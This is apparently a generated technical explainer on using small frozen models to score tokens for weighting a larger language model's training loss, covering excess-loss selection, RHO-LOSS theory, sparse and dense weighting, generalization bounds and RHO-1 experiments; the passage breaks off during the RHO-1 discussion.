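# Small Frozen Models as Token Scorers for Training Larger Models, and When Their Guidance Fails

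## How a frozen model's token scores change a larger model's loss

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token, or piece of text, given the tokens before it. Ordinary training adds up the model's errors over a large body of text and counts every token equally. Token weighting makes some tokens count more than others. Since about 2024, researchers have tried to improve on ordinary training by using a second model that is frozen, meaning it is no longer trained, and that may be much smaller than the one in training. The frozen model processes the same text, and its errors help set each token's weight.

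### Tokens, losses and weights

A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) gives the example of the name Melquíades, which becomes four tokens, "Mel", "qu", "í" and "ades".

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the standard training procedure. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The target is the token that actually comes next, so nobody has to label the text. The token loss, which measures the error at one position, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the target. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.37 and 0.0025 give losses of about 0.1, 1 and 6. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to reduce the sum of these losses.

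A few hard tokens can make up most of a sentence's loss, even when every token has the same weight. For the words "inspired by the prints in one of Melquíades' books", Helm and colleagues list one model's loss on each of the thirteen tokens. The loss is 8.75 on "inspired" and 0.02 on "of". Four tokens ("inspired", "prints", "one" and "Mel") make up about 91 percent of the total.

Tokens with a high loss are often not worth learning. In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. They saved a copy after every billion tokens and tracked the losses on about 320,000 held-out tokens. The loss fell clearly for only 26 percent of these tokens. It stayed low for 51 percent, stayed high for 11 percent, and rose for 12 percent. A model's own loss on a token at one moment doesn't show whether more training will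 lower it, which is the reason for using a second model.

The tool for acting on such information is the weighted loss:

L = − Σᵢ wᵢ · log p(yᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here yᵢ is the token at position i, p is the probability from the model in training, and wᵢ is the loss weight, which is zero or larger. Setting every wᵢ to 1 gives ordinary training, the uniform baseline. A weight of 2 affects the sum the same way as adding a second copy of that token in the same context, and a weight of 0 removes the token's loss. Many methods fit this formula. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) writes several of them this way and notes that they differ only in the choice of weight.

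A token with weight zero adds nothing to the loss, but the model still processes it as context for the tokens that follow. When a paper reports training on 60 percent of the tokens, the model has therefore still processed all of them. Helm and colleagues point out that zero weights don't speed up the backward pass, the part of training that computes how to change the parameters.

### The procedure

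Training changes the parameters of one model, called the trained model. A second model, the scorer, supplies the comparison and is frozen, meaning that its parameters don't change.

1. Choose a scorer, or train one.
2. Freeze the scorer and record its loss on every token of the training text.
3. Run the trained model on a batch of that text and take its current loss on every token.
4. Compare the two losses token by token to get a score.
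5. Turn the scores into weights.
6. Multiply the trained model's losses by the weights, add them up, and update the trained model only.
7. Return to step 3 with the next batch.

Research groups handle step 1 quite differently. Lin and colleagues trained their mathematical scorer on about half a billion tokens of selected high-quality text, then used it to score a web corpus of about 14 billion tokens. In their main experiments, the scorer and the model being trained started from the same base model, so the two were the same size. Helm and colleagues used models from Llama, Meta's family of openly released language models, without special training. Some of their scorers had about an eighth as many parameters as the model being trained.

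The two models normally need the same vocabulary. If one splits "Melquíades" into four tokens and the other into three, their losses can't be compared token by token. Lin and colleagues mention that aligning the tokens of different vocabularies might solve this, but leave it for later work.

Step 2 needs to be done only once. Neither the scorer nor the text changes, so a developer can store the scorer's loss on each token and reuse it in later runs. A score that compares the two models also uses the trained model's current loss, which changes with every update, but training already computes it.

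Some methods compute each token's weight from the frozen model's output alone, so the final weight can be stored too. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule for fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns a task from example answers. The paper estimates that when the scorer is as large as the trained model, a single scoring pass adds about a third to the computation for training once through the data, or about a sixth if training goes through it twice. This assumes that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

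A smaller scorer is faster, but by less than its size suggests. On eight A100 processors, Helm and colleagues needed about 17 hours to score a corpus of old books with an 8-billion-parameter model and 9.3 hours with a 1-billion-parameter model. One training run of the larger model took around 30 hours.

Step 6 assumes that each weight is treated as a constant during the update. To update a model, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which small changes to the parameters would lower the loss. The weights usually depend on the losses of the model being trained, so the gradient could in principle flow through them too, but practitioners block this. *PORT* (2026), a method for learning from pairs of better and worse answers, does the same. Its weights may change as the model changes, but no gradient passes through their calculation.

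If the weight on a token were the trained model's own probability p for it, and the gradient also passed through that weight, the weighted loss would be −p · log p. This is zero when p is 1 and also approaches zero as p does. When p is below about 0.37, gradient descent would therefore reduce the loss by making the correct token even less likely. With the weight held constant, the gradient can only push p upward.

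### Turning losses into scores

The most common score is the excess loss:

excess loss = trained model's loss − scorer's loss

Lin and colleagues use the difference between the two models' losses to find tokens on which the trained model has a high loss and the scorer a low one. If the scorer predicts a token easily, the token is probably learnable, and if the trained model still has a high loss on it, that model has probably not learned it yet. Tokens that both models predict well score near zero, and so do tokens that both predict badly. This improves on using the trained model's loss alone, which would give the badly predicted tokens high scores. Earlier work used the same difference, derived probabilistically, to select whole training examples.

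The excess loss is the trained model's loss on a token minus the scorer's. Because each loss is a negative log probability, *ssToken* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes this difference as log(scorer's probability / trained model's probability). An excess loss of 2 means that the scorer gave the actual token about 7.4 times the probability that the trained model gave it. A negative value means that the trained model gave the token a higher probability than the scorer did.

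Sparse weighting ranks the tokens by score, gives the top fraction κ a weight of 1/κ each, and gives the rest a weight of zero. Dividing by κ keeps the average weight at 1, so the size of the loss stays comparable with ordinary training. Lin and colleagues rank tokens within a batch and keep 60 percent for their 1.1-billion-parameter model and 70 percent for their 7-billion-parameter model.

Dense weighting gives every token a graded weight. In the version of Helm and colleagues, the scores first have to be zero or larger. For a text of N tokens, the method rescales them to sum to N and then blends them with equal weights:

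normalised scoreᵢ = N · scoreᵢ / (sum of all scores)

wᵢ = λ + (1 − λ) · normalised scoreᵢ

λ ranges from 0, where the weights are the normalised scores, to 1, where every weight is 1 and the scorer has no influence. The weights sum to N for any λ, so developers can keep the learning rate (the size of each update) they would use in ordinary training. Helm and colleagues mostly set λ to 0.75, which keeps every token at three quarters of its normal weight or more.

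The sparse scheme ignores how large the scores are, so one extreme score can't distort it, but it discards any signal in the dropped tokens. It also needs κ to be set in advance, and Helm and colleagues doubt that one value suits every dataset, or even every sequence within a dataset, since some text is much noisier than other text. Dense weighting keeps all the tokens, but one extreme score can take a large part of the total weight. Its rescaling also discards the scores' absolute size, so dividing every score by ten would leave the weights unchanged. When the two models nearly agree everywhere, the small remaining differences therefore get as much emphasis as large ones did before.

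Other dense formulas avoid the rescaling. *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation* (2026) concerns models that process a long text in separate blocks. It runs one frozen model twice, with the text in blocks and with the full text, and subtracts each token's full-text loss from its loss in blocks. It then sets negative differences to zero, multiplies by α, and adds a floor β to get the token's weight. With its settings for Qwen models (α = 0.2, β = 0.1), a token with a difference of 2 gets a weight of 0.5, and a token with no difference gets 0.1. This five-to-one ratio is much larger than a blend at λ = 0.75 usually produces.

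### A worked example with four tokens

The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic. The sparse column keeps the half of the tokens with the highest excess loss. The dense column uses λ = 0.75 and the absolute value of each score, so a score of −1.5 counts as 1.5.

| Token | Trained model's loss | Scorer's loss | Excess loss | Sparse weight (κ = 0.5) | Dense weight (λ = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
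| One | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Two | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.31 |
| Three | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.78 |
| Four | 2.5 | 4.0 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.17 |

For the dense column, the absolute scores are 0, 2.0, 0.1 and 1.5, which add up to 3.6. Token two's normalised score is 4 × 2.0 / 3.6, or about 2.22, and its weight is 0.75 + 0.25 × 2.22, or about 1.31.

Both schemes treat tokens one and two as intended. Both models predict token one easily, so both schemes reduce its weight in the loss. The method is designed to find tokens like token two, which the scorer predicts well and the trained model does not.

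The sparse scheme handles token three badly. The scorer's loss on it is almost as high as the trained model's, so by this measure the model has almost nothing left to learn from it. The scheme keeps it anyway because it must keep two of the four tokens, and token three's score of 0.1 is the second highest. Although the scheme is meant to filter out such tokens, it raises this one's share of the total loss from about half (6.0 of 11.6) under equal weights to two thirds (12 of 18). The dense weights do better, cutting its share to about 40 percent.

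A batch of four tokens is an extreme case. In a batch of a million, token three would be kept only if fewer than half of the others scored above 0.1. But at any batch size, the cut-off depends on the other tokens in the batch, and keeping a fixed share of tokens means keeping low-scoring ones whenever there are too few high-scoring ones.

Token four's score is misleading for a different reason. The larger model gave the correct token a probability of about 0.08, and the scorer gave it about 0.02. The larger model's loss is already lower than the scorer's, so the excess loss is negative and the sparse scheme drops the token. Yet a loss of 2.5 leaves plenty of room for improvement. A better scorer with a loss of 0.5 on the same token would have produced a score of 2.0, the same as token two's. The low score reflects the scorer's limits and is very weak evidence about whether the larger model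 could still learn the token.

The same doubt applies to token three. Its scorer loss of 5.9 might mean that the token is close to random, as in a serial number, or that the scorer is too small to predict it. The excess loss is 0.1 in both cases. This ambiguity may not matter much when the scorer is as capable as the trained model. Using a smaller scorer saves compute but makes the ambiguity worse.

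In the dense column, token four regains a weight of 1.17 only because the scheme ignores the sign of the score. Helm and colleagues chose absolute values for a setting in which the scorer receives less of the preceding text than the trained model. If the scheme set negative scores to zero instead, the four weights would be about 0.75, 1.70, 0.80 and 0.75, and token four would again have the lowest weight, tied with token one.

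### Other scoring rules

Rules other than excess loss can turn the same frozen model's output into very different weights. The simplest rule in Wang and colleagues uses the frozen model's probability for the actual token as the weight. Applied to the scorer's column above, it gives about 0.90, 0.37, 0.003 and 0.02. Token three gets almost no weight, which avoids the problem in the sparse scheme, but token one, which both models already predict well, now has the largest weight. Wang and colleagues recognise this bias toward easy tokens. Their alternative rule adds up the frozen model's probabilities for all tokens no more likely than the actual one, and keeps the actual token if the sum is at least one half. The frozen model's top prediction therefore always passes, even when its probability is low.

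*Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) does the opposite, blending equal weights with weights that rise with the frozen model's loss. Under such a rule, token three would get the largest weight. Whether a high scorer loss should raise or lower a token's weight depends on the goal of training, not on whether the scorer is frozen.

Qin and colleagues drop the separate scorer. They argue that training one takes time and money, and that a stronger model with the same vocabulary isn't always available. Instead, they subtract the trained model's current loss on each token from its earlier loss, so tokens on which the model has recently improved score high. Suppose the scorer's column above showed the trained model's earlier losses. Token four, whose loss would have fallen from 4.0 to 2.5, would rank first, and token two, whose loss would have risen from 1.0 to 3.0, would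 rank last, which reverses the excess-loss ranking. At the beginning of training, the current and earlier models are the same, so the selection is close to random.

### How weights change what the model learns

Token weights can change where training ends up as well as how fast the model learns. Helm and colleagues note that equal weights are preferable with unlimited data, because the best possible model under equal weights matches the true distribution of the text. The reason to use unequal weights must therefore be either the limits of real training or a wish to learn something other than the corpus as it stands.

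In *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analyze what happens when each token's loss is weighted by the probability a frozen model gives that token. In any given context, the trained model's ideal probabilities become proportional to each token's frequency in the data multiplied by the frozen model's probability for it. Suppose a phrase continues with A 60 percent of the time and with B 40 percent, and the frozen model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8. The products are 0.12 and 0.32, which rescale to about 27 and 73 percent, whereas ordinary training would settle at 60 and 40. The trained model would therefore prefer the rarer continuation, even though every target came from real text.

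This happens because the weight depends on which token came next. If A and B had the same weight in that context, the model would still settle at 60 and 40, and the weight would only change how much that context mattered compared with others. Excess loss also depends on which token came next, so it can shift the balance too.

Hu and colleagues contrast frozen weights with weights computed from the trained model's own current probabilities, which make the target change as the model trains. In an idealised calculation where each step reaches its optimum, the ratio of A's probability to B's is multiplied by 1.5 (60 divided by 40) at every step. After ten steps it has grown almost 58-fold, and in the limit the model puts all its probability on the most common continuation. Frozen weights avoid this, but they make the frozen model's faults a permanent part of the target.

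Excess-loss weighting falls between these two cases, and neither result covers it directly, because its score compares the frozen scorer's loss with the changing loss of the model being trained. A token's score shrinks as the trained model's probability approaches the scorer's, which should limit the pull on that token. But the fixed share κ and the dense scheme's rescaling both keep the total weight the same, however small the remaining gaps between the two models.

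### How this differs from distillation and weak labels

Two better-known techniques also use one language model to train another. One is distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities across the whole vocabulary. Wang and colleagues split the distillation loss at each position into two parts. The first covers the token that actually came next and has the same form as an ordinary token loss weighted by the teacher's probability for that token. The second pulls the student's probabilities for all the other tokens toward the teacher's.

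Weighting by the frozen model's probability keeps only the part of the distillation loss for the actual token. Wang and colleagues tested whether the part for all other tokens helped, using a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student, both built for mathematics. Results were best without that part and got worse as it was given more influence. This is weak evidence about small scorers guiding large models, because the teacher was larger than the student and the test didn't mix in the ordinary loss or soften the teacher's probabilities, as distillation commonly does.

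Weighting also needs much less storage than distillation, which matters for a large corpus. It needs one number per position, while distillation needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, which is tens of thousands of numbers or more at each position.

In experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trains on labels from a weaker model. The weaker model's mistakes become targets, so the strong model has to be more accurate than the labels it learns from. In token weighting, the targets come from the text, and the scorer's losses only set how much each target counts toward the larger model's loss.

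Token four shows how the methods differ. The correct next token has a probability of 0.08 under the larger model and 0.02 under the scorer. Distillation from the scorer would pull the larger model's probability down toward 0.02. Training on the scorer's labels would very likely replace the correct token with a wrong one, since the scorer's best guess is almost certainly a different token. Sparse weighting skips the token and misses a chance to improve on 0.08, while the dense scheme with absolute scores pushes the larger model toward the correct token slightly harder than usual.

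## The theoretical case for a small scorer and where its assumptions break

The excess-loss score comes from a method for choosing whole training examples, most of them images. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) derived it from probability theory in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* and called the method reducible holdout loss selection, or RHO-LOSS. The exact score requires too much computation, so they replaced it with a series of approximations, two of which produce the small frozen scorer.

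### From held-out data to a difference of two losses

At each training step, RHO-LOSS scores a batch of random examples and updates the model on those with the highest scores. In most of the paper's experiments, it selects 32 examples from a batch of 320. Each example has an input x, such as a photograph, and a label y, such as "dress".

Earlier methods of this kind tried to lower the loss on the training data. Mindermann and colleagues set aside a holdout set from the same source and look for the example that would most lower the loss on that. Let D be the data the model has trained on so far, and let the holdout set H consist of inputs x_H and labels y_H. The best candidate (x, y) is the one that maximises

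log p(y_H | x_H, D, x, y)

Measuring this directly would mean training on every candidate in turn and testing on the holdout set each time. Bayes' rule avoids that by swapping the roles of the candidate's label and the holdout labels:

log p(y_H | x_H, D, x, y) = log p(y | x, D, H) + log p(y_H | x_H, D, x) − log p(y | x, D, x_H)

The next step assumes conditional independence, meaning that an input without its label gives no help in predicting the label of another input. An unlabelled photograph x then makes no difference to the holdout labels, and the unlabelled holdout photographs make no difference to y. The right-hand side becomes

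log p(y | x, D, H) + log p(y_H | x_H, D) − log p(y | x, D)

The middle term is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the choice. Since a loss is a negative log probability, the other two terms give the score:

score = loss on y after training on D − loss on y after training on D and H

The rule works because the candidate helps predict the holdout labels exactly as much as the holdout set helps predict the candidate's label. Suppose the current model gives the candidate's label a probability of 0.2, and would give it 0.6 after learning from the holdout set. Training on the candidate would then triple the joint probability of the holdout labels, and the score is log 3, about 1.1. Statisticians call this quantity pointwise mutual information, and later work uses it to relate a token to distant text.

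The derivation covers the choice of a single example. Taking the 32 highest-scoring examples at once is nearly optimal only if training on one barely changes the scores of the others. Two near-copies of the same photograph would both score high, although the second adds little.

The argument is harder to apply to language. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (Fan and Jaggi, 2023) extends the derivation to language models, but it scores whole samples of text. For a single token, the input is the preceding text, which contains the targets for all earlier positions, so the inputs are no longer free of labels. Treating a whole document as one example avoids this problem, but selecting individual tokens within a document, as Lin and colleagues do, goes beyond what the derivation supports.

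### Why redundant, noisy and irrelevant examples score low

Like a token, a whole example scores high only when the trained model's loss on it is high and the scorer's is low. A redundant example, one the trained model has already learned, can't score higher than the trained model's low loss on it, because the scorer's loss is subtracted from that and is never negative.

The scorer does badly on noisy examples too. If someone has labelled a photograph of a shirt "shoe", nothing in the holdout set helps to predict that label. The scorer also does badly on irrelevant examples (here, inputs unlike most of the data), because the holdout set it was trained on contains few similar cases.

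Mindermann and colleagues checked this by giving 10 percent of the training images random labels. Selecting the images with the highest training loss picked far more corrupted ones than random selection did, while RHO-LOSS avoided them. The score needed both of its terms on the corrupted-label version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Selecting by training loss alone gave a final accuracy of 28 percent, and selecting by low scorer loss alone gave 62 percent, compared with 85 percent for random selection and 91 percent for RHO-LOSS.

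### The three approximations

The exact score assumes Bayesian inference, in which a model keeps a probability distribution over all possible parameter values and updates it with every example. This is infeasible for neural networks, so the first approximation is ordinary gradient training, which keeps a single set of parameters. The second is to train the scorer on the holdout set only and never update it, although the exact score requires a scorer that has also learned from D. The third is to make the scorer smaller than the model being trained.

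Mindermann and colleagues tested how much each approximation changes the selection on an easy task, recognising handwritten digits. They first built a compute-intensive reference version that used five networks together and, after every new batch, trained them until they stopped improving. They then added the approximations one at a time and measured the rank correlation with the reference version's scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

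| Approximation, added to those above it | Rank correlation with the reference version |
|---|---|
| One network instead of five | 0.75 |
| One gradient step per batch | 0.76 |
| Scorer never updated | 0.63 |
| Scorer with about a quarter of the parameters | 0.51 |

A correlation of 0.51 means much of the original order is not preserved. Some of this change comes from the test itself, because each version selects different data, which makes the models diverge. The figures also cover only the first pass through the data, when the trained model still has the most to learn.

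Freezing the scorer worked better in longer runs. On CIFAR-10, the trained model reached 75 percent accuracy in 24 passes through the data with an updated scorer and 30 with a frozen one, but it eventually reached 90 percent with the frozen scorer and only 88 with the updated one. Mindermann and colleagues give two reasons. First, when both models train on a mislabelled image, their losses on it fall together, so the difference between the two losses stays large and the method may select the image again. Second, the data are selected to fill the trained model's current gaps rather than the scorer's, so training on them makes the scorer worse. In a run with 20 percent corrupted labels, the updated scorer's accuracy fell over time, and the trained model ended at 86.1 percent instead of 88.6.

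In these tests, Mindermann and colleagues also replaced a scorer of the same design as the trained model with a simple network that had 21 times fewer parameters. The small scorer's accuracy was 7 to 11.5 percentage points below the trained model's on three image datasets, yet it sped up training at least as much as the larger scorer. One small scorer also worked for seven network designs, failing only for VGG11 on CIFAR-10. The small scorer still gave high losses to corrupted labels and rare classes, so it steered selection away from both.

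The largest test used Clothing-1M, over a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels from the web. The scorer, a fairly small image network called ResNet18, trained on a tenth of the data and reached only 62 percent accuracy. The same scorer scored data for 40 training runs across five architectures. On average, the runs reached uniform selection's best accuracy in 18 times fewer steps, and their final accuracy was 2 percentage points higher.

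This is better evidence for weak scorers than for small ones. MobileNet v2, one of the five architectures, has fewer parameters than the ResNet18 scorer. The models being trained had been pretrained on another large image collection, while the scorer started from scratch. The speedup is also measured in steps, and each step scores ten times as many images as it trains on. For one of the five architectures, total computation fell 2.7-fold, and in later tests with equal computation the rule failed to beat a baseline.

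In *REDUCR*, Bankes, Bogunovic and colleagues (2023) ran their own comparison on Clothing-1M, using a ResNet18 as both the scorer and the model being trained. RHO-LOSS raised average accuracy from 69.6 to 71.1 percent, but accuracy on the worst class fell from 39 to 28 percent, with large differences between runs. They point out that examples from rare classes have little effect on the holdout loss, so the rule may not select them. This follows from the derivation, which aims for a low average loss. In text, a rare dialect or programming language could suffer in the same way, because the scorer's loss can be high both on rare text and on text that is wrong.

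### Remaining learning and the scorer's shortfall

In the exact formula, the scorer has learned from everything the trained model has seen and from the holdout set as well. A small frozen scorer loses that advantage, and the trained model can overtake it. To see what happens then, let the best loss for a token be the lowest loss the larger model could reach on it by training on the corpus, without memorising that particular passage. Subtracting this best loss from both terms leaves the score unchanged:

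excess loss = (trained model's loss − best loss) − (scorer's loss − best loss)

The first bracket is the remaining learning, which the score should measure. The second is the scorer's shortfall. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) splits a weak model's loss in much the same way, to decide when the weak model should pass a question to a stronger predictor. One part is irreducible even for an ideal predictor, and the rest comes from the weak model's errors. Passing the question on can reduce only the second part. Excess loss doesn't separate the two, which is why token three in the earlier example was ambiguous.

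Some predictions follow from the formula alone, but training experiments have to show whether they matter in practice. The score puts two tokens in the right order whenever they differ more in remaining learning than in shortfall. A shortfall that is the same for every token cancels out, however large it is, so a scorer can be much worse than the trained model and still rank the tokens perfectly.

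That is enough for sparse weighting, but dense weighting also uses the size of the scores. Suppose two tokens have 2.0 and 0.5 of remaining learning, a ratio of four to one, and the scorer's shortfall is 1 on both. The scores are then 1.0 and −0.5. Helm and colleagues use absolute values, which reduces the ratio to two to one.

The ranking fails when the shortfall is concentrated on tokens that only the larger model can learn. In the invented figures below, both models can learn token A, only the larger model can learn token B well, and token C is close to random.

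| Token | Scorer's shortfall | Remaining learning, early | Score, early | Remaining learning, late | Score, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Early in training, the score wrongly puts A ahead of B, but both rank above the nearly random token. Late in training, B has by far the most left to learn but ranks last, behind C. The frozen scorer's shortfall stays the same while the amount left to learn shrinks, until the shortfall determines the order. In the limit, the highest scores go to the tokens on which the small model is about as good as the larger one will ever be. The fourth token in the earlier example had the same problem.

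How much damage this does depends on the weighting scheme. A sparse scheme that keeps only tokens with positive scores stops training on B once the trained model's loss on B falls to the scorer's. Any further progress on B must come from what the model learns on other tokens. Under a dense scheme with λ at 0.75, the model keeps learning B at close to the usual rate.

The evidence on late training is mixed. In the image tests of *Bandit Guided Submodular Curriculum for Adaptive Subset Selection* (2025), RHO-LOSS reached fairly good accuracy within a few passes through the data, then barely improved and ended below other selection methods. This matches the predicted pattern, but the paper didn't measure the scorer's shortfall, and a lack of variety in the selected images could produce the same curve. Bankes and colleagues found that the excess losses of selected images became unstable late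 in training unless they set negative values to zero. They suspect this happened for a different reason, because the several scorers in their method, each specialised in one class, conflicted with each other.

The results of Mindermann and colleagues count against the prediction, at least for images. Their small scorers were clearly less accurate than the models being trained, yet those models still exceeded the best accuracy reached with uniform selection. Possibly, small scorers are nearly as good as large ones on the images where scorer accuracy matters. These include corrupted images, because no model can predict a random label, and very easy images. The gap may matter more for language, since larger models keep improving on rare facts and complicated passages that small models never learn to predict.

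Fan and Jaggi report a failure in language modeling that may have a related cause. They used an 82-million-parameter model to order the training data of a 124-million-parameter model. Their score was the small model's loss early in its own training minus its loss at the end, so it contained no information about the larger model's progress. The larger model did better than with random ordering in five of six settings. It did worse in the setting that started with the narrowest selection of text and widened it most slowly. Fan and Jaggi suggest that this schedule didn't account for the different speeds at which the two models learn.

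They also found that scores weren't comparable between kinds of text. When they ranked the whole corpus together, Wikipedia and general web pages filled most of the top places, while code and technical Q&A mostly fell into the bottom quarter. Training in that order improved results in four of the seven domains and worsened them in the other three, including code. Ranking the text within each domain improved results in all seven. A shortfall that differs between domains would distort excess loss in a similar way, so ranking within domains should help there too.

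### Scorers trained on better data

A small scorer trained on cleaner or more relevant text can have a lower loss on some tokens than the larger model could ever reach by training on the raw corpus, so it isn't always the inferior copy that the argument has assumed so far. Its shortfall on those tokens is negative, which raises their scores. The score then also reflects how closely a token resembles the scorer's training data.

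The derivation allows for this because the holdout set defines the goal. If H consists of careful mathematical writing, the tokens that best help the model predict such writing should score highest. Lin and colleagues chose their scorer's training text for a similar reason. Such a scorer may not need to be very capable, as long as it can tell the wanted text from the rest. Its limits still matter when it ranks difficult tokens within the wanted text.

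Fine-tuning experiments by Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, fit this account. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the top 60 percent of tokens by excess loss, using either an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tuned to follow instructions as the scorer, or the 3-billion-parameter model itself after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples from the same data pool. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the larger scorer got 84 percent and the smaller one 75, but the model trained with the larger scorer did slightly worse (75.9 percent against 77.4). On a science test, the larger scorer gave the better result by less than a point. Pang and colleagues suggest that the larger scorer may have been no better than the smaller one on text like the training data, but they didn't test this.

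### Generalization bounds

The derivation gives a reason to use the score but guarantees nothing about the trained model. *Model Steering* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provided the first such guarantee for learning with a reference model, the paper's term for the scorer. The guarantee is a generalization bound, an upper limit on a model's average loss on new data that holds with high probability.

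Their method minimises a weighted average of excess losses under the worst weights an adversary could choose, with a limit on how far the weights may depart from equality. Different ways of setting the limit give different weighting schemes. One puts all the weight on the examples with the highest excess loss, which is sparse weighting, except that it ranks the whole dataset instead of a batch. Another makes the weights grow exponentially with excess loss, a form of dense weighting. In slightly simplified notation, the bound is

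R(trained) ≤ R(best) + √( (2ρ/n) · Var(ℓ_best − ℓ_ref) ) + C/n

R is a model's average loss on new data, "best" means the best model in the same family as the trained one, n is the number of training samples, and ρ controls the limit on the weights. Var(ℓ_best − ℓ_ref) is the variance across examples of the gap between the best model's loss and the reference model's. C is a constant that grows with ρ and with the range of possible losses.

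This gap equals the scorer's shortfall, up to sign. The bound loosens when the shortfall varies across examples, but a shortfall that is the same on every example has zero variance and doesn't affect the bound, even if it is large. The theory and the ranking argument therefore depend on the same condition, that the shortfall be uniform across examples.

The bound holds for a reference model of any quality, but a weak one can make it useless. Without a reference model, the corresponding bound contains the variance of the best model's own loss. Wei and colleagues expect the gap to vary much less than that, on the assumption that the reference model is trained well enough for its losses to resemble the best model's. A small scorer may not meet this condition. If the two models' losses have equal variance, the reference model loosens the bound whenever the correlation between them is below one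 half. (The printed bound also lacks a factor of 2 that the theorem behind it has in front of the square root; this comparison uses the same factor on both sides.)

A second result applies when the reference model belongs to the same family as the trained model:

R(trained) ≤ R(ref) + C/n

The guarantee covers a smaller scorer only if some setting of the larger model's parameters reproduces it exactly. Even then, if the scorer is weak, it means only that the larger model won't end up much worse than the scorer. Wei and colleagues use this result to argue that matching a reference model trained on m samples takes only on the order of √m new ones. Their argument gives no estimate of how much data the larger model needs to surpass the scorer.

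The proofs also assume losses within a fixed range, a training procedure that finds the exact minimum, and independent samples, though neighbouring tokens in a text are far from independent. The proof covers one limit on the weights, not the one that produces sparse selection, though Wei and colleagues expect similar results for others. C depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. If that dimension were one billion, which is modest for a language model, the term C/n alone would exceed the whole range of possible losses until n passed about 9.5 trillion. The bound helps show which property of the scorer matters, but it can't predict the loss of a real language model.

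Wei and colleagues tested their method on CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Without a reference model, the trained model reached 67.4 percent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. A reference model that scored only 63.3 percent raised this to 68.8. Reference models that scored 76.2 and 81.4 percent raised it to 69.2 and 68.7, so the weak one helped about as much as the strong ones. An existing method that uses excess loss to select the training pairs ended between 56 and 58 percent, well below training without a reference model. With the weak reference model, the variance of the loss fell by about 40 percent, as the theory requires, but they didn't report this figure for the stronger ones, so the experiment can't show whether the variance explains which reference models work.

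Other theoretical work also shows that a better model doesn't always select better data. In *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023) proved this for selection from unlabelled data, where a surrogate model predicts the missing labels. In an image experiment, surrogates trained on 1,472 and 14,720 examples led to about the same test error. Excess loss uses the actual label or next token, so these proofs don't carry over directly.

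Pang and colleagues give a bound on the trained model's error, assuming that each token either should or shouldn't count in training. The bound is the share of tokens for which the selection method makes the wrong decision, plus a term that shrinks as the number of training tokens grows. Ordinary training counts every token, so its share of wrong decisions is the share of tokens that shouldn't count. The bound is lower for selection if selection reduces the share of wrong decisions by more than the second term grows from training on fewer tokens. With a million tokens, 60 percent of them kept, and 90 percent confidence, a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point is enough.

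This condition is easy to meet, but it compares two upper limits on error, so the method with the lower limit can still have the higher error. The bound also assumes that tokens are independent. It is more useful for showing the weakness of a fixed scorer, whose share of wrong decisions stays the same however much text it processes. If a small scorer regularly rejects tokens that only the larger model could learn, those rejections count as wrong decisions, and more data from the same source won't bring the bound below the level they set.

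## Training runs in which scorer and trained model read the same context

In theory, a scorer much weaker than the trained model can still rank tokens well if it falls short by a similar amount on every token. Much of the practical evidence comes from *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the RHO-1 paper, which brought excess-loss selection to language model pretraining. It reports average gains of more than 10 points on mathematics tests, using a scorer as large as the model it guided. In one run described in an appendix, a much smaller scorer produced a gain of 0.9 points.

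### Which tokens the model is still learning

The case for dropping tokens starts from the loss patterns described earlier. As TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) trained on mathematical web pages, its loss clearly fell on only about a quarter of held-out tokens. Lin and colleagues fitted a straight line to each token's losses over the run and sorted the tokens into four groups. A token counts as falling or rising if its line drops or climbs by more than 0.2. The remaining tokens count as low if their final loss is no higher than the average over all tokens, and as high otherwise. The results for Mistral 7B (about 7 billion parameters) were similar, with 28 percent of tokens falling, 13 percent rising, 51 percent low and 8 percent high.

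These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. A token that starts with a loss of 0.15 can't drop by 0.2, so it doesn't count as falling even if the model learns it completely, whereas a token that drops from 6.0 to 5.7 does count. Lin and colleagues found that most tokens whose losses swung widely came from messy text such as timetables, bibliographic references and gibberish, but some were ordinary conjunctions, word endings and punctuation marks, so the tokens that don't settle aren't all noise. Equal weighting clearly includes many tokens on which little changes, but only a training run can show whether a model does better without them.

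### Scorers as large as the trained model

All of the RHO-1 runs are continued pretraining, in which a finished model trains further on new text. For mathematics, TinyLlama and Mistral 7B each trained on 15 billion tokens from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. The loss counted only the tokens with the highest excess loss, the top 60 percent for TinyLlama and the top 70 percent for Mistral. The baseline for each was the same model trained on the same tokens, all weighted equally.

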